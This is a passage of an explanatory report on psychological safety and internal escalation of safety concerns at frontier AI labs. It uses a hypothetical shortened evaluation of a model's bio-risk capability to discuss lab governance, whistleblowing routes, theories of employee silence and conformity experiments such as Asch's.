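# Psychological Safety and Internal Escalation of Concerns Inside AI Labs

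## Raising a safety concern inside an AI lab: the terms and the routes

Frontier AI developers, also called labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees test new models for dangerous abilities, and sometimes one of them comes to believe that the company is about to make a mistake. What happens next depends partly on psychological safety, the shared belief in a group that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes and object without being punished or humiliated. It also depends on internal escalation, which means taking a concern past the people who first dealt with it to someone in the same organization with more authority or independence. A company can have either one without the other, since staff may distrust a well-written procedure too much to use it, and a friendly team may listen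 to every objection without changing anything.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier developer works on a test of whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The plan calls for 400 tasks, with several attempts at each. Nine days before the launch date, her colleagues stop after 260 tasks and one attempt at each, because another team needs the computers. The summary for management puts the model below the danger threshold and leaves out the change of plan. She suspects the full test would have given a different result, but she isn't sure.

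Her doubt is technically reasonable. A model that fails a task once may succeed on the tenth try or with better tools, so testers try to draw out its best performance, a process called "elicitation". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. There has also been a similar real case. In an October 2024 entry in its safety policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, and that it had finished one round three days late. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each instance.

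### Who decides on a launch

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, because of its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

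OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, not just test scores. That evidence includes how sound the tests were, which is what the engineer doubts.

Companies give this judgment to different people. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises leadership, and a board committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little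 to the risk other developers already create. Google DeepMind (2025) asks its teams for a safety case, an assessable argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company has since extended such reviews to some large internal rollouts.

So the engineer's 260 tasks are reported upward through a summary, a review and a recommendation, and the people who could stop the launch may never learn that 140 tasks are missing. Leaders do sometimes stop a launch. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. Johnson (2026) described the same decision in *Anthropic announces six-week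 delay for latest frontier model to address security* as a six-week delay that Amodei might extend in January.

### What insiders see first

Nobody outside the company could raise the engineer's concern, because nobody outside knows about the missing tasks. Employees can know much more than the public. Under Anthropic's rules, for example, the company publishes a redacted risk report every three to six months and gives the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. It expects those employees to object if the public version omits too much. OpenAI lists employee escalation, automated monitoring and user feedback among the ways it detects safety incidents.

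The gap between what insiders and outsiders know is widest for models that a company has not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe staff who doubted that their employers could safely release their newest systems. Most readers could not check those fears against the models themselves. But insiders can also lack information. The engineer may not know that another team ran the full 400 tasks on a nearly identical model last month. If so, a five-minute reply would put her mind at rest, but she has to ask first.

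### Misconduct, broken commitments and honest disagreement

Her concern might turn out to involve misconduct, such as someone deleting alarming results before writing the summary. The company then has to establish the facts, hear from the person she accuses and possibly discipline him, and it owes both of them discretion throughout.

The company may instead have broken a published safety commitment, for example by running only part of a test that its framework promised in full. This can happen without bad faith, as Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024 illustrate. Someone has to compare the wording of the promise with what happened, fix the gap and inform whoever oversees the framework. An internal report of such a breach is a noncompliance report. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that a California law, SB 53, makes a large developer's published framework legally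 binding, with penalties of up to one million dollars per violation.

However, the policy wording an employee relies on can change. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version in force since July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot promise to do alone, and it describes the goals in the company's safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. A shortfall that would once have counted as a breach may now count as a missed goal, even though it is just as dangerous.

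Finally, everyone may have followed the rules. If the framework asks for "adequate" testing and the team lead sincerely thinks 260 tasks are adequate, an investigator would find no violation. The engineer needs a competent person from outside the team to weigh her argument and give her a reasoned answer. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Under this policy, the company reviews AI safety concerns separately from misconduct, without a formal investigation. Its earlier policy (OpenAI, 2024) listed AI safety only as a matter of violated laws or company rules.

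Misclassifying a concern does damage. If the company treats an honest disagreement as misconduct, the engineer ends up accusing her colleagues of wrongdoing. If it treats a broken commitment as a disagreement, a reviewer may confirm that the right people made the decision and close the case. The engineer often can't classify the concern herself. OpenAI, for instance, treats noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern but intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The label can therefore depend on what her colleagues intended, and she knows only that they stopped early.

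### Following the concern

Researchers use the word "voice" to mean speaking up at work to change or stop something the organization does. The engineer's first chance to do this is in the team meeting. Everyone there will know at once that the doubt is hers, but the colleague who runs the test can simply rerun it, which makes this the easiest remedy available to her. She risks looking slow, ill-informed or disloyal in the busiest week of the year. Perhaps three other people noticed the missing tasks and each decided to let it go. Organizational silence is the widespread withholding of concerns, which looks like agreement to a manager.

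If she goes to her manager privately, only he knows that she raised the concern. He can ask for the remaining tasks or escalate the matter, but he probably cannot move the launch date. He also rates her work and assigns the interesting projects. Retaliation is harm done to an employee because she raised a concern, and it ranges from dismissal to quiet exclusion. OpenAI's definition includes isolating someone and cutting her responsibilities, but it exempts "honest feedback or performance management". If she gets a poor rating three months later, she may never find out whether it was retaliation or an honest assessment. Field studies have tried to measure how often people who raise concerns face retaliation.

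Raising a concern at the launch review brings it closer to the decision, though how close depends on the company. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The reviewers will learn the name of the engineer who raised the concern, and so will the product teams whose work she is holding up. A junior engineer may not be part of the review, in which case she has to persuade someone who is, and that person takes on part of the risk.

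She could instead write to the whole company. Anthropic counts a general forum for sharing concerns among its three channels for staff. Hundreds of colleagues may read her post. Reading it won't let them change the decision, but some may supply facts she lacks or add their names, and executives may find a long thread hard to ignore. Nearly everyone at the company could learn that she raised the concern, and colleagues will remember what happened to her. If she suffers for posting and they keep their own doubts to themselves as a result, their silence is called a chilling effect.

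The compliance office offers more anonymity. Many companies run an integrity line, a hotline or web form that usually accepts anonymous reports, and OpenAI tells its staff that it cannot use metadata to identify an anonymous reporter. But if only six people knew that the test stopped at 260 tasks, mentioning this in a report narrows the possible reporters to those six. Compliance staff also cannot judge a biology test without expert help, and the obvious experts may be the reporter's own team leads. Compliance staff can escalate the concern, but they cannot halt a launch themselves.

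Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer receives noncompliance reports and also approves launch decisions. The company therefore offers a second recipient, an executive who does not report to that officer, and involves a board member when a report concerns the officer's own conduct. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, has pointed out that the procedure covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An engineer who disagrees about a risk but does not suspect a breach has to use another route.

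A board's safety committee can have real power over a launch, as OpenAI's does. But OpenAI says company leaders brief that committee on the safety evaluations, so its members may hear of the shortened test only if the engineer's report reaches them separately. OpenAI's compliance team and its experts decide whether to send a concern that far. Few people would learn her name this way, but they would include some of the most powerful in the company, and executives may hold it against her that she went over their heads. Timing is also a problem, because she has nine days and a board may hear of reports much less often. Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on noncompliance reports, with faster notice when the company has confirmed a report and it involves a material safety risk.

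In external whistleblowing, an employee takes a concern beyond the board to someone outside the organization, such as a regulator, a legislator or the press. Kodama and Chen name the California Attorney General, federal authorities and the European AI Office as possible recipients. She can choose whether to give officials her name, but her employer may guess who she is from the questions they ask. Officials can investigate and seek penalties, but a penalty may come long after the release. The law protects some employees for some disclosures, and Kodama and Chen suggest seeing a lawyer first, even before using an internal channel.

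A journalist may promise to keep her name secret, but can influence the launch only through publicity. This is the most legally dangerous route. OpenAI classes unauthorized disclosure of confidential information to the media as misconduct, and OpenAI (2026) adds that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. Publicity may still work. Amodei announced Anthropic's pause six days after Mills's article appeared, although the dates don't show whether the article, arguments inside the company or the test results persuaded him.

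### The evidence on whether people speak and what follows

Whether someone in the engineer's position would speak, and what would happen to her, are questions of fact. Several kinds of evidence bear on them, each with its own question to answer:

- Theories of voice and silence: what makes a person who sees a problem decide that speaking is pointless or too dangerous?
- Laboratory experiments on conformity and dissent: how far do people bend to a group, and do results from strangers in a short session hold for colleagues with careers at stake?
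- Surveys and field studies: how often do employees with concerns raise them, how often do they suffer for it, and how closely do those workplaces resemble an AI lab?
- Experience in other fields with ombudspersons (independent, confidential advisers who do not rule on a case), speak-up guardians and formal dissent procedures: do these change decisions, or mainly support the person who is worried?
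- Company policies and hotline figures: what have developers promised, and do employees use the channels?
- Law: which employees may report what, to whom, and what can they do if the company punishes them anyway?
- The history of open forums at technology companies: what happens to frank argument once leaders begin to restrict it?
- Dismissals and exit agreements: did the person lose a job or a right to speak because of the concern, or for another reason?
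- Insiders' accounts of their own labs: does loyalty to a mission make objections harder, and how typical are the people who write about it?
- Petitions and resignations: did the leaders change course, and would they have done so anyway?

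## Theories of why employees speak up or stay silent

An engineer who knows that her team ran only 260 of 400 tasks can object, keep quiet or look for another job. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what customers and members do when an organization gets worse. Exit means leaving, and voice means objecting. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives them more reason to object. Hirschman thought that easy exit could weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. When a worried researcher quits, for example, her lab loses an internal critic. But managers also have more reason to listen to someone who might resign.

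### Fear and futility

Many employees neither leave nor argue. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) treated this as a problem of whole workforces, not just timid individuals, and blamed how top managers think and behave. Managers dislike negative feedback, especially from subordinates, and tend to dismiss it or attack the credibility of whoever brings it. Many also assume, without saying so, that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. A manager who thinks this way will take an objection to a launch as resistance or a failure to understand the plan, and staff notice when he then asks for fewer opinions.

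Employees may come to believe that speaking up is riskier or more futile than it is. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of Morrison and Milliken's argument, gives the example of an employee who dissents and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues who know little about the promotion decision connect the two events, and word spreads through the company that dissenters get punished. Similarly, a few ignored suggestions can convince people that managers ignore all of them. Such beliefs form most easily among colleagues who resemble each other, stay for a long time and depend on each other's work. Morrison and Milliken assembled this theory from earlier research and did not test the whole chain of causes.

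Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken describe a climate in which people see speaking up as dangerous, futile or both. Fear and futility need different remedies. An engineer who fears a bad rating for objecting to a launch would be helped by reporting anonymously, or by seeing that the last person who objected is doing well. If she believes that the launch date is already fixed, neither of these gives her a reason to speak. She would need to see that a concern can reach someone with the power to delay the launch, and that earlier concerns changed something. Employees often see speaking up as futile even where nobody mentions punishment. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, which Milliken and Morrison wrote with Patricia Hewlin, describes interviews with 40 employees at knowledge-based companies, most of whom had kept a concern from their supervisors. The third most frequent reason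 they gave was that raising it would make no difference.

### A simple decision rule

A formula shows how fear and futility combine. Let p be the chance that speaking changes the decision and B the value the employee puts on changing it. Let r be the chance of retaliation and C the harm it would do her. She speaks if p × B is greater than r × C. The numbers below are invented, and B and C can be in any unit as long as it is the same for both.

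| Situation | p | B | r | C | p × B | r × C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking under her own name | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2 | 40 | 5 | 8 | Silence |
| Anonymity lowers the risk | 0.1 | 50 | 0.05 | 40 | 5 | 2 | Speech |
| Anonymity also weakens the message | 0.03 | 50 | 0.05 | 40 | 1.5 | 2 | Silence |

Anonymity can weaken a message because reviewers cannot judge the sender's expertise and may be unable to ask which tasks the team skipped. In this example, the anonymous engineer speaks up if p is above 0.04. If she thinks the launch is almost settled and puts p at 0.01, she would speak up only if the company cut the risk of retaliation below about one in eighty. In that case, the company would probably do better to try to raise p.

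Her decision depends on what she believes about p and r. Suppose the true risk is 0.05 but she believes from office gossip that it is 0.2. She stays silent when she would have done better to speak, and accurate figures on how earlier cases ended could change her mind. If the true risk is 0.2, though, a reassuring speech from the chief executive would only lead her to speak up when she would have done better to stay silent.

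The rule leaves out how silence affects the employee. Morrison and Milliken point to the stress of knowing about a problem while acting as if it did not exist. The rule also leaves out the sense of duty that leads some people to object whatever their chances of success. Either consideration is a reason to speak up and might decide a close case.

A more serious difficulty is that people often don't calculate at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where people held back even suggestions meant to help the company, and then used surveys to see whether the same beliefs turned up more widely. They identified five unspoken rules:

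- The boss identifies with the way things are done now, so criticism of the work is criticism of him.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up damages your career.

These beliefs helped explain silence beyond what other factors accounted for. Only the last is plainly about punishment. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that people may feel no intense fear, only a sense that speaking would be out of place.

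The engineer could break most of these rules just by voicing her concern. She suspects a problem but has no solid data. Escalating would mean bypassing her team lead, and raising the matter at the launch review would embarrass him. A promise of no retaliation would not change her belief that a decent colleague stays quiet without proof. A manager could address that belief directly by asking the team before each launch what they are unsure about and cannot yet prove.

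### When many people see the same flaw

The decision rule describes a sole witness, but often several people have noticed the same problem, and each can hope that another will raise it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game and links it to "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of bystanders to leave helping to each other.

Suppose N employees know about the missing tasks. If at least one of them speaks, the team repairs the test and everyone gains b. Each person who speaks loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody speaks, nobody gains anything. An employee is therefore better off staying silent if a colleague will speak, but better off speaking if nobody else will.

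The employees could solve this by agreeing who will do it. Without an agreement, game theorists look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone stays silent with the same probability q and nobody can do better by changing course. The chance that nobody speaks follows in a few steps:

1. A person who speaks gets b − c for certain.
2. A person who stays silent gets b unless all the N − 1 others are silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). On average she gets b × (1 − q^(N−1)).
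3. In equilibrium the two options pay the same, since otherwise everyone would pick the better one. So b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1)), which simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b.
4. Each person therefore stays silent with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).
5. The chance that all N stay silent is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

If c/b = 0.3 and there are two witnesses, each stays silent 30% of the time, and both stay silent 9% of the time. With ten witnesses, each stays silent about 87% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports the flaw is about 26%, almost three times as high as with two. That chance approaches 30% as the group grows.

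The decision rule fits into this game if additional people speaking up would not raise the chance of success. Then b is p × B and c is r × C. In the middle row of the table, b is 5 and c is 2, so a lone witness speaks up. If ten people are in her position, the chance that none of them speaks up is about 36%.

In experiments, people volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts. Individuals do hold back more in larger groups, but those groups have not reliably been more likely to end up with no volunteer. The model also assumes that one person speaking up is enough. In a lab, an executive who would ignore one employee might listen to ten, and a company may find it harder to punish ten people than one. If the risk to each person falls steeply enough as others join in, a larger group can even become more likely to act. Still, a manager should not assume that someone would have said something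 just because many people saw the results. The manager could give one named person the job of reporting every departure from a test plan, or question each tester separately, so that nobody can leave it to a colleague.

### A shared mission and two opposite predictions

These theories describe an employee who already has a doubt and is deciding what to do with it. A group can also affect whether she has the doubt at all, which matters at a lab whose staff joined because they believe in its mission.

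The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of how groups suppress dissent in 1972, under the name "groupthink". He studied foreign policy disasters, including the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War, and compared them with decisions that turned out well, such as the Marshall Plan. He concluded that members of a close-knit group are in danger of valuing agreement above accuracy when the group is under stress, cut off from outside experts and led by someone who has made his preference plain. They censor their doubts, explain away warnings and assume the group is morally good. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the others.

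If Janis was right, a lab full of people who joined to make AI safe is especially prone to groupthink, and the more devoted they are, the fewer objections they would raise in a launch review. The engineer's colleagues may reason that a company as careful as theirs would never release a dangerous model, so the missing tasks can't matter much.

The evidence for groupthink is much weaker than its fame suggests. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. None supported the full sequence Janis proposed, in which certain conditions produce the symptoms of groupthink and the symptoms lead to a bad decision. In laboratory groups, how much the members liked each other made little difference. Groups told to limit discussion did discuss less, but their decisions were usually no worse.

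*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes an analysis of ten political decisions in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that pressure for agreement was strongly linked to faulty structures and procedures but had little or no connection with the closeness of the group. Esser also reports that the jury in the trial of the car maker John DeLorean worked methodically and showed no symptoms of groupthink, even though most of Janis's danger signs were present. Researchers who study fiascoes know how they ended, which makes it easy to find symptoms. Even so, this evidence gives a lab more reason to worry about a launch review with no fixed method than about friendly colleagues.

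Clark McCauley's reanalysis of Janis's cases, which Esser also covers, distinguishes two situations that look the same from outside. McCauley argued that some advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions agreed in public but disagreed in private, while in four other decisions the group had really persuaded its members. An anonymous channel might have helped the private doubters, but it doesn't help a team whose members have persuaded each other to drop their doubts. A lab in that position needs a reviewer who was never part of the team.

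The psychologist Dominic Packer made a nearly opposite prediction in his 2008 normative conflict model. He accepted that people who identify strongly with a group usually conform to its norms more than others do. But he argued that they are also the most likely to challenge a norm they believe is harming the group, because they care about the group. Members with weaker ties tend to drift away instead. In experiments on the model, strongly identified people became willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could hurt their group, but not after thinking about how it hurt individuals.

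Some workplace evidence supports the idea. *Loyal rebels?* (2017) examined employees who break rules to help their organization or the people it serves. Working adults who identified more with their organization broke rules for this reason more often, but only if the conflict between its rules and their own standards made them uncomfortable.

*Voices of Loyal Members* (Jung and Choi, 2025) examined how loyal members who speak up are rated. It surveyed 455 cadets at a South Korean military academy. Peers rated how much each cadet spoke up, and officers rated the cadet's performance. Cadets who identified more with the academy spoke up more. Among strong identifiers, those who spoke up more also got better ratings, but among weak identifiers speaking up made no significant difference. This is encouraging for loyal engineers, but the academy officially encourages suggestions, and the survey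 asked about everyday proposals and disagreements rather than concerns that could delay a product launch. The study also can't show that loyalty caused the better ratings.

Janis would expect devotion to the lab's mission to suppress objections, while Packer would expect it to produce them once staff see the launch as a threat to that mission. The engineer's commitment pushes her to speak if she sees the missing tasks as a betrayal of the company's purpose, but it gives her a reason to keep quiet if her managers convince her that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful competitor.

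Under the decision rule, commitment alone does little to determine whether an employee speaks up. A devoted employee places a higher value, B, on getting the decision right, but C also rises because she has more to lose if colleagues she admires push her out. Doubling both B and C in the first row of the table gives 10 against 16, so she still stays silent.

An engineer's objection may sound like something the lab's opponents would say. *Social Identity and Dissent* reports experiments in which left-leaning and right-leaning Israelis punished dissenters on their own side more when the dissent matched the other side's position. Those who identified most strongly with their side were especially harsh. If AI labs resemble political camps in this respect, an engineer who repeats a well-known critic's argument would be punished more than one who bases the same point on the company's own test plan,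 and her most dedicated colleagues would be the harshest.

Even if Packer is right, people who identify strongly with their group may speak up too late. Jung and Choi note that in his model they stay silent, though uneasy, until the discomfort becomes overwhelming, which may take months when the engineer has only nine days.

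## Laboratory experiments on conformity and dissent

An engineer who keeps quiet in a launch review may have several reasons at once, and an observer can rarely separate them. In a laboratory, researchers can change one feature of a situation and see whether people speak differently. The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments of this kind in the early 1950s to learn what people would say when everyone around them denied something they could plainly see.

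### One person against the group

Asch gathered seven to nine male students in a classroom and showed them two cards, one with a single line and one with three. Each student in turn said aloud which of the three lines matched the single one. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that was off by at least three quarters of an inch. The remaining student didn't know this, and he sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own.

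*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reported on 123 students from three colleges who judged the lengths of lines in a group. When the rest of the group was wrong, the students gave a wrong answer 36.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for people who judged the same lines without a group. The full table in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) shows that 29 students never gave in and six gave in all 12 times. *The line between conformity and resistance* (Jetten and Hornsey, 2014) points out that the students contradicted the group about twice for every time they went along with it, even though the experiment is famous as proof of conformity.

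Students facing one opponent erred 3.6% of the time, those facing two erred 13.6% and those facing three 31.8%, but adding more opponents, up to 15, made little difference. Unanimity mattered much more than group size. When one other person gave the right answers, students made a quarter as many errors. Asch also tried a dissenter whose answers were even further from the truth than the majority's, and errors still dropped to 9%. A colleague who objects to a launch for a bad reason may therefore make it easier for the engineer to mention the missing tasks.

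A dissenter who later joins the majority is less help to others who disagree. In one version of the experiment, 27 students had a truthful partner for the first six trials, and 18 of them resisted the group completely. Then the partner joined the majority, and the students began to give in about as often as people who had never had a partner. When the partner instead made an excuse and left the room, errors rose less. In an AI lab, someone who raises a concern and then publicly withdraws it might leave other doubters no more willing to speak up than before.

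Asch interviewed the students afterwards. Some who gave in had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others went along to avoid spoiling his results, or to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves. McCauley later drew much the same distinction among presidential advisers. Everyone who gave in underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason for caution with surveys that ask employees how often they hold back.

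### Money, opinions and anonymity

Many researchers have repeated the experiment. Bond and Smith, in *Culture and conformity*, combined 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, still found substantial conformity when they recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and analysed the answers of 202. Each participant sat with five confederates, who gave wrong answers on six of ten line tasks, and participants followed those wrong answers 33% of the time. In another, randomly assigned group, participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Their error rate was 25%, which suggests that a small reward for accuracy reduces conformity but does not eliminate it.

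Franzen and Mader then asked everyone five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. The share of participants who said that trade unions should have more power was 72% when the confederates said so and 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

The 38-point gap and the error rate for lines measure different things, although Franzen and Mader consider them remarkably close. Without group pressure, people make almost no mistakes about the lines, so that error rate reflects a push in one direction. The 38-point gap combines a push towards "yes" in some groups with a push towards "no" in others, so the average push in either direction was smaller. The experiment also cannot show whether anyone changed their mind or only their answer.

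The questions were mild, and Franzen and Mader note that participants may hardly have thought about them before. By contrast, Jetten and Hornsey cite research in which people who held a minority view on a social issue that mattered to them showed almost no conformity, and some moved further away from the majority. An engineer who is certain that a launch is dangerous may be just as stubborn. The engineer with the shortened test cares a great deal but isn't certain, so her colleagues could sway her more easily.

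Anonymity can reduce conformity but does not always prevent it. In another version of the line experiment, the group spoke aloud but the student wrote down his answer, and conformity fell markedly. However, Franzen and Mader also describe a 1955 experiment in which the psychologist Richard Crutchfield found strong conformity even though people answered anonymously. He asked whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of 40 people who answered alone, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of 50 people who believed that others had agreed.

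### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that a company could get the benefit of a single dissenter by appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a plan. She tested this in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, participants discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Nemeth had picked a case in which nearly everyone favors a low amount, and the other group members' messages were scripted. Some participants saw only agreement, some saw one person argue for a high amount out of conviction, and some saw the same arguments from a person whom the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate. Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced a real dissenter had the most thoughts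 of their own and weighed both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, reported the second experiment. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with identical scripted objections. The objections came from either a real dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with her assigned arguments, and one known to believe them. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored the number and quality. Participants who heard the real dissenter did better than those who heard any of the advocates, even the one who believed her arguments but was known to have been assigned the role. Nemeth suggests that playing a role shows no courage,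 and that people engage less with an opponent they can't hope to persuade.

This should worry a manager who opens a launch review by naming the anxious engineer as devil's advocate. He may want to protect her, and the role might do so, since colleagues are unlikely to resent an objection that the chair requested. But they may also treat the 140 missing tasks as part of the exercise. Like anonymity, the role could lower both the risk of retaliation and the chance of changing the decision. The manager would do better to ask who has doubts about the launch and let her answer for herself.

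An appointed critic may well be better than none when nobody in the room disagrees. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 research summary by Schwenk, in which people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Nemeth's experiments do not rule this out, because they counted thoughts and solutions, whereas a launch review has to reach one sound decision.

Experiments with groups whose members really disagree have found similar results. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start, others were split, and some of each used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and a real split counteracted this better than a devil's advocate did. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*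 (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) found that the two can also work together. Groups making a series of investment decisions were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when their members had disagreed at the outset and one of them also played devil's advocate.

Asch's students could see the right answer for themselves, but in a launch review the relevant facts may be scattered among several people. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied this problem by asking 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had different information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups that began by agreeing on a weaker candidate rarely found the best one, and disagreement improved the decisions. At the lab, the engineer knows that testing stopped early, while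 someone on another team may know that the model improves sharply with better tools. If both assume the matter is settled, they might not mention what they know.

### How managers rate people who object

Dissent can improve a decision and still harm the dissenter. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, with supportive voice, which defends them. The paper combines one field study with two experiments, all of which Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarizes:

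| Study | Type | Who took part | How challengers fared compared with supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Field data | 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors | Lower performance ratings |
| 2 | Experiment | 45 business students and working professionals, playing managers | Lower ratings for performance and loyalty, seen as more threatening, ideas less welcome |
| 3 | Experiment | 51 teams of four undergraduates, running a fictional bookstore chain | Lower performance ratings, ideas less welcome |

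The restaurant study used real appraisals, but its result could also be explained by weaker performers complaining more. The second study addressed that problem by having people judge an employee from written material. This was less realistic, since participants had no launch date to meet and would not see the employee again. Because the studies agree, the result is more convincing than it would be from any one of them alone. Burris also found that managers' impressions of loyalty and threat helped explain their ratings.

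Burris compared people who challenged with people who supported, but an engineer deciding whether to speak is choosing between challenging and saying nothing. Challengers could get worse ratings than supporters and still do better than silent colleagues. According to Burris (2022), some studies link speaking up to higher performance ratings, while other scholars argue that managers who feel threatened rate the speaker lower. A good relationship with the boss may not help much. *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows*, from the University of Notre Dame, describes a study that followed both employees and managers. Employees who felt close to their managers were no more likely to bring them challenging messages, and the managers were no more receptive.

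The engineer's objection is also hard to classify. She is defending the company's own test plan, which sounds supportive, but a product manager will hear a challenge to the launch date.

### From the laboratory to a launch review

Companies cannot use these experiments to estimate what share of their engineers would stay silent. Asch's students had to answer when their turn came, so they could avoid disagreeing only by giving a false answer, whereas an engineer in a meeting can say nothing. Silence is probably easier than lying, so Asch's figure could understate how many people would hold back at work.

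Asch reported that at one of the three colleges in his line experiments, the group often included the student's acquaintances and sometimes his friends. This bears on a common complaint about the experiments, that strangers have no reason to care what the others think. The error rate at that college was 33.4%, compared with 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two, and the differences were not statistically significant. This puzzled Asch, because the students there seemed to find the experience hardest. They had also had more encouragement to think independently, which may have offset the pressure from friends. However, *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which people conformed more to members of their own group than to outsiders. That effect may also apply in a lab whose staff share a mission, but the students in Asch's experiments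 risked at most 20 minutes of awkwardness, and nobody in the room had power over their careers.

Money may also work differently in a company. The students in Bern earned their francs by contradicting a group that was wrong, but an engineer who owns shares in her company may gain from a successful launch, which can give her a financial reason to side with the majority. Even a reward for accuracy can increase conformity when the right answer is hard to see. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which 90 people tried to identify a suspect while two confederates gave wrong answers. The chance to win $20 for accuracy cut errors by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased conformity when it was difficult. A disputed risk is much more like the difficult task, though the sample was small and other experiments on money have produced conflicting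 results.

Following others is also more reasonable when the answer is unclear. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that 260 tasks are enough, and that each of her colleagues judges such questions correctly 60% of the time. If one colleague says the test is adequate, the odds are multiplied by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and her estimate rises to 60%. If four colleagues reach that view independently, the odds become 1.5⁴, about 5 to 1, and her estimate should rise to about 84%. But if three of them merely repeated the first, she has only one independent opinion and should stay at 60%. She couldn't distinguish these cases by listening to the meeting, but a manager could by asking all four for a written judgment before they talk.

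## Surveys and field studies of psychological safety and retaliation

People in field studies, unlike Asch's students, have to keep working for the same boss afterward. Researchers can rarely assign people to frightening or kind managers, so they usually ask people how safe they feel and compare the answers with how their teams behave.

### The seven-item scale

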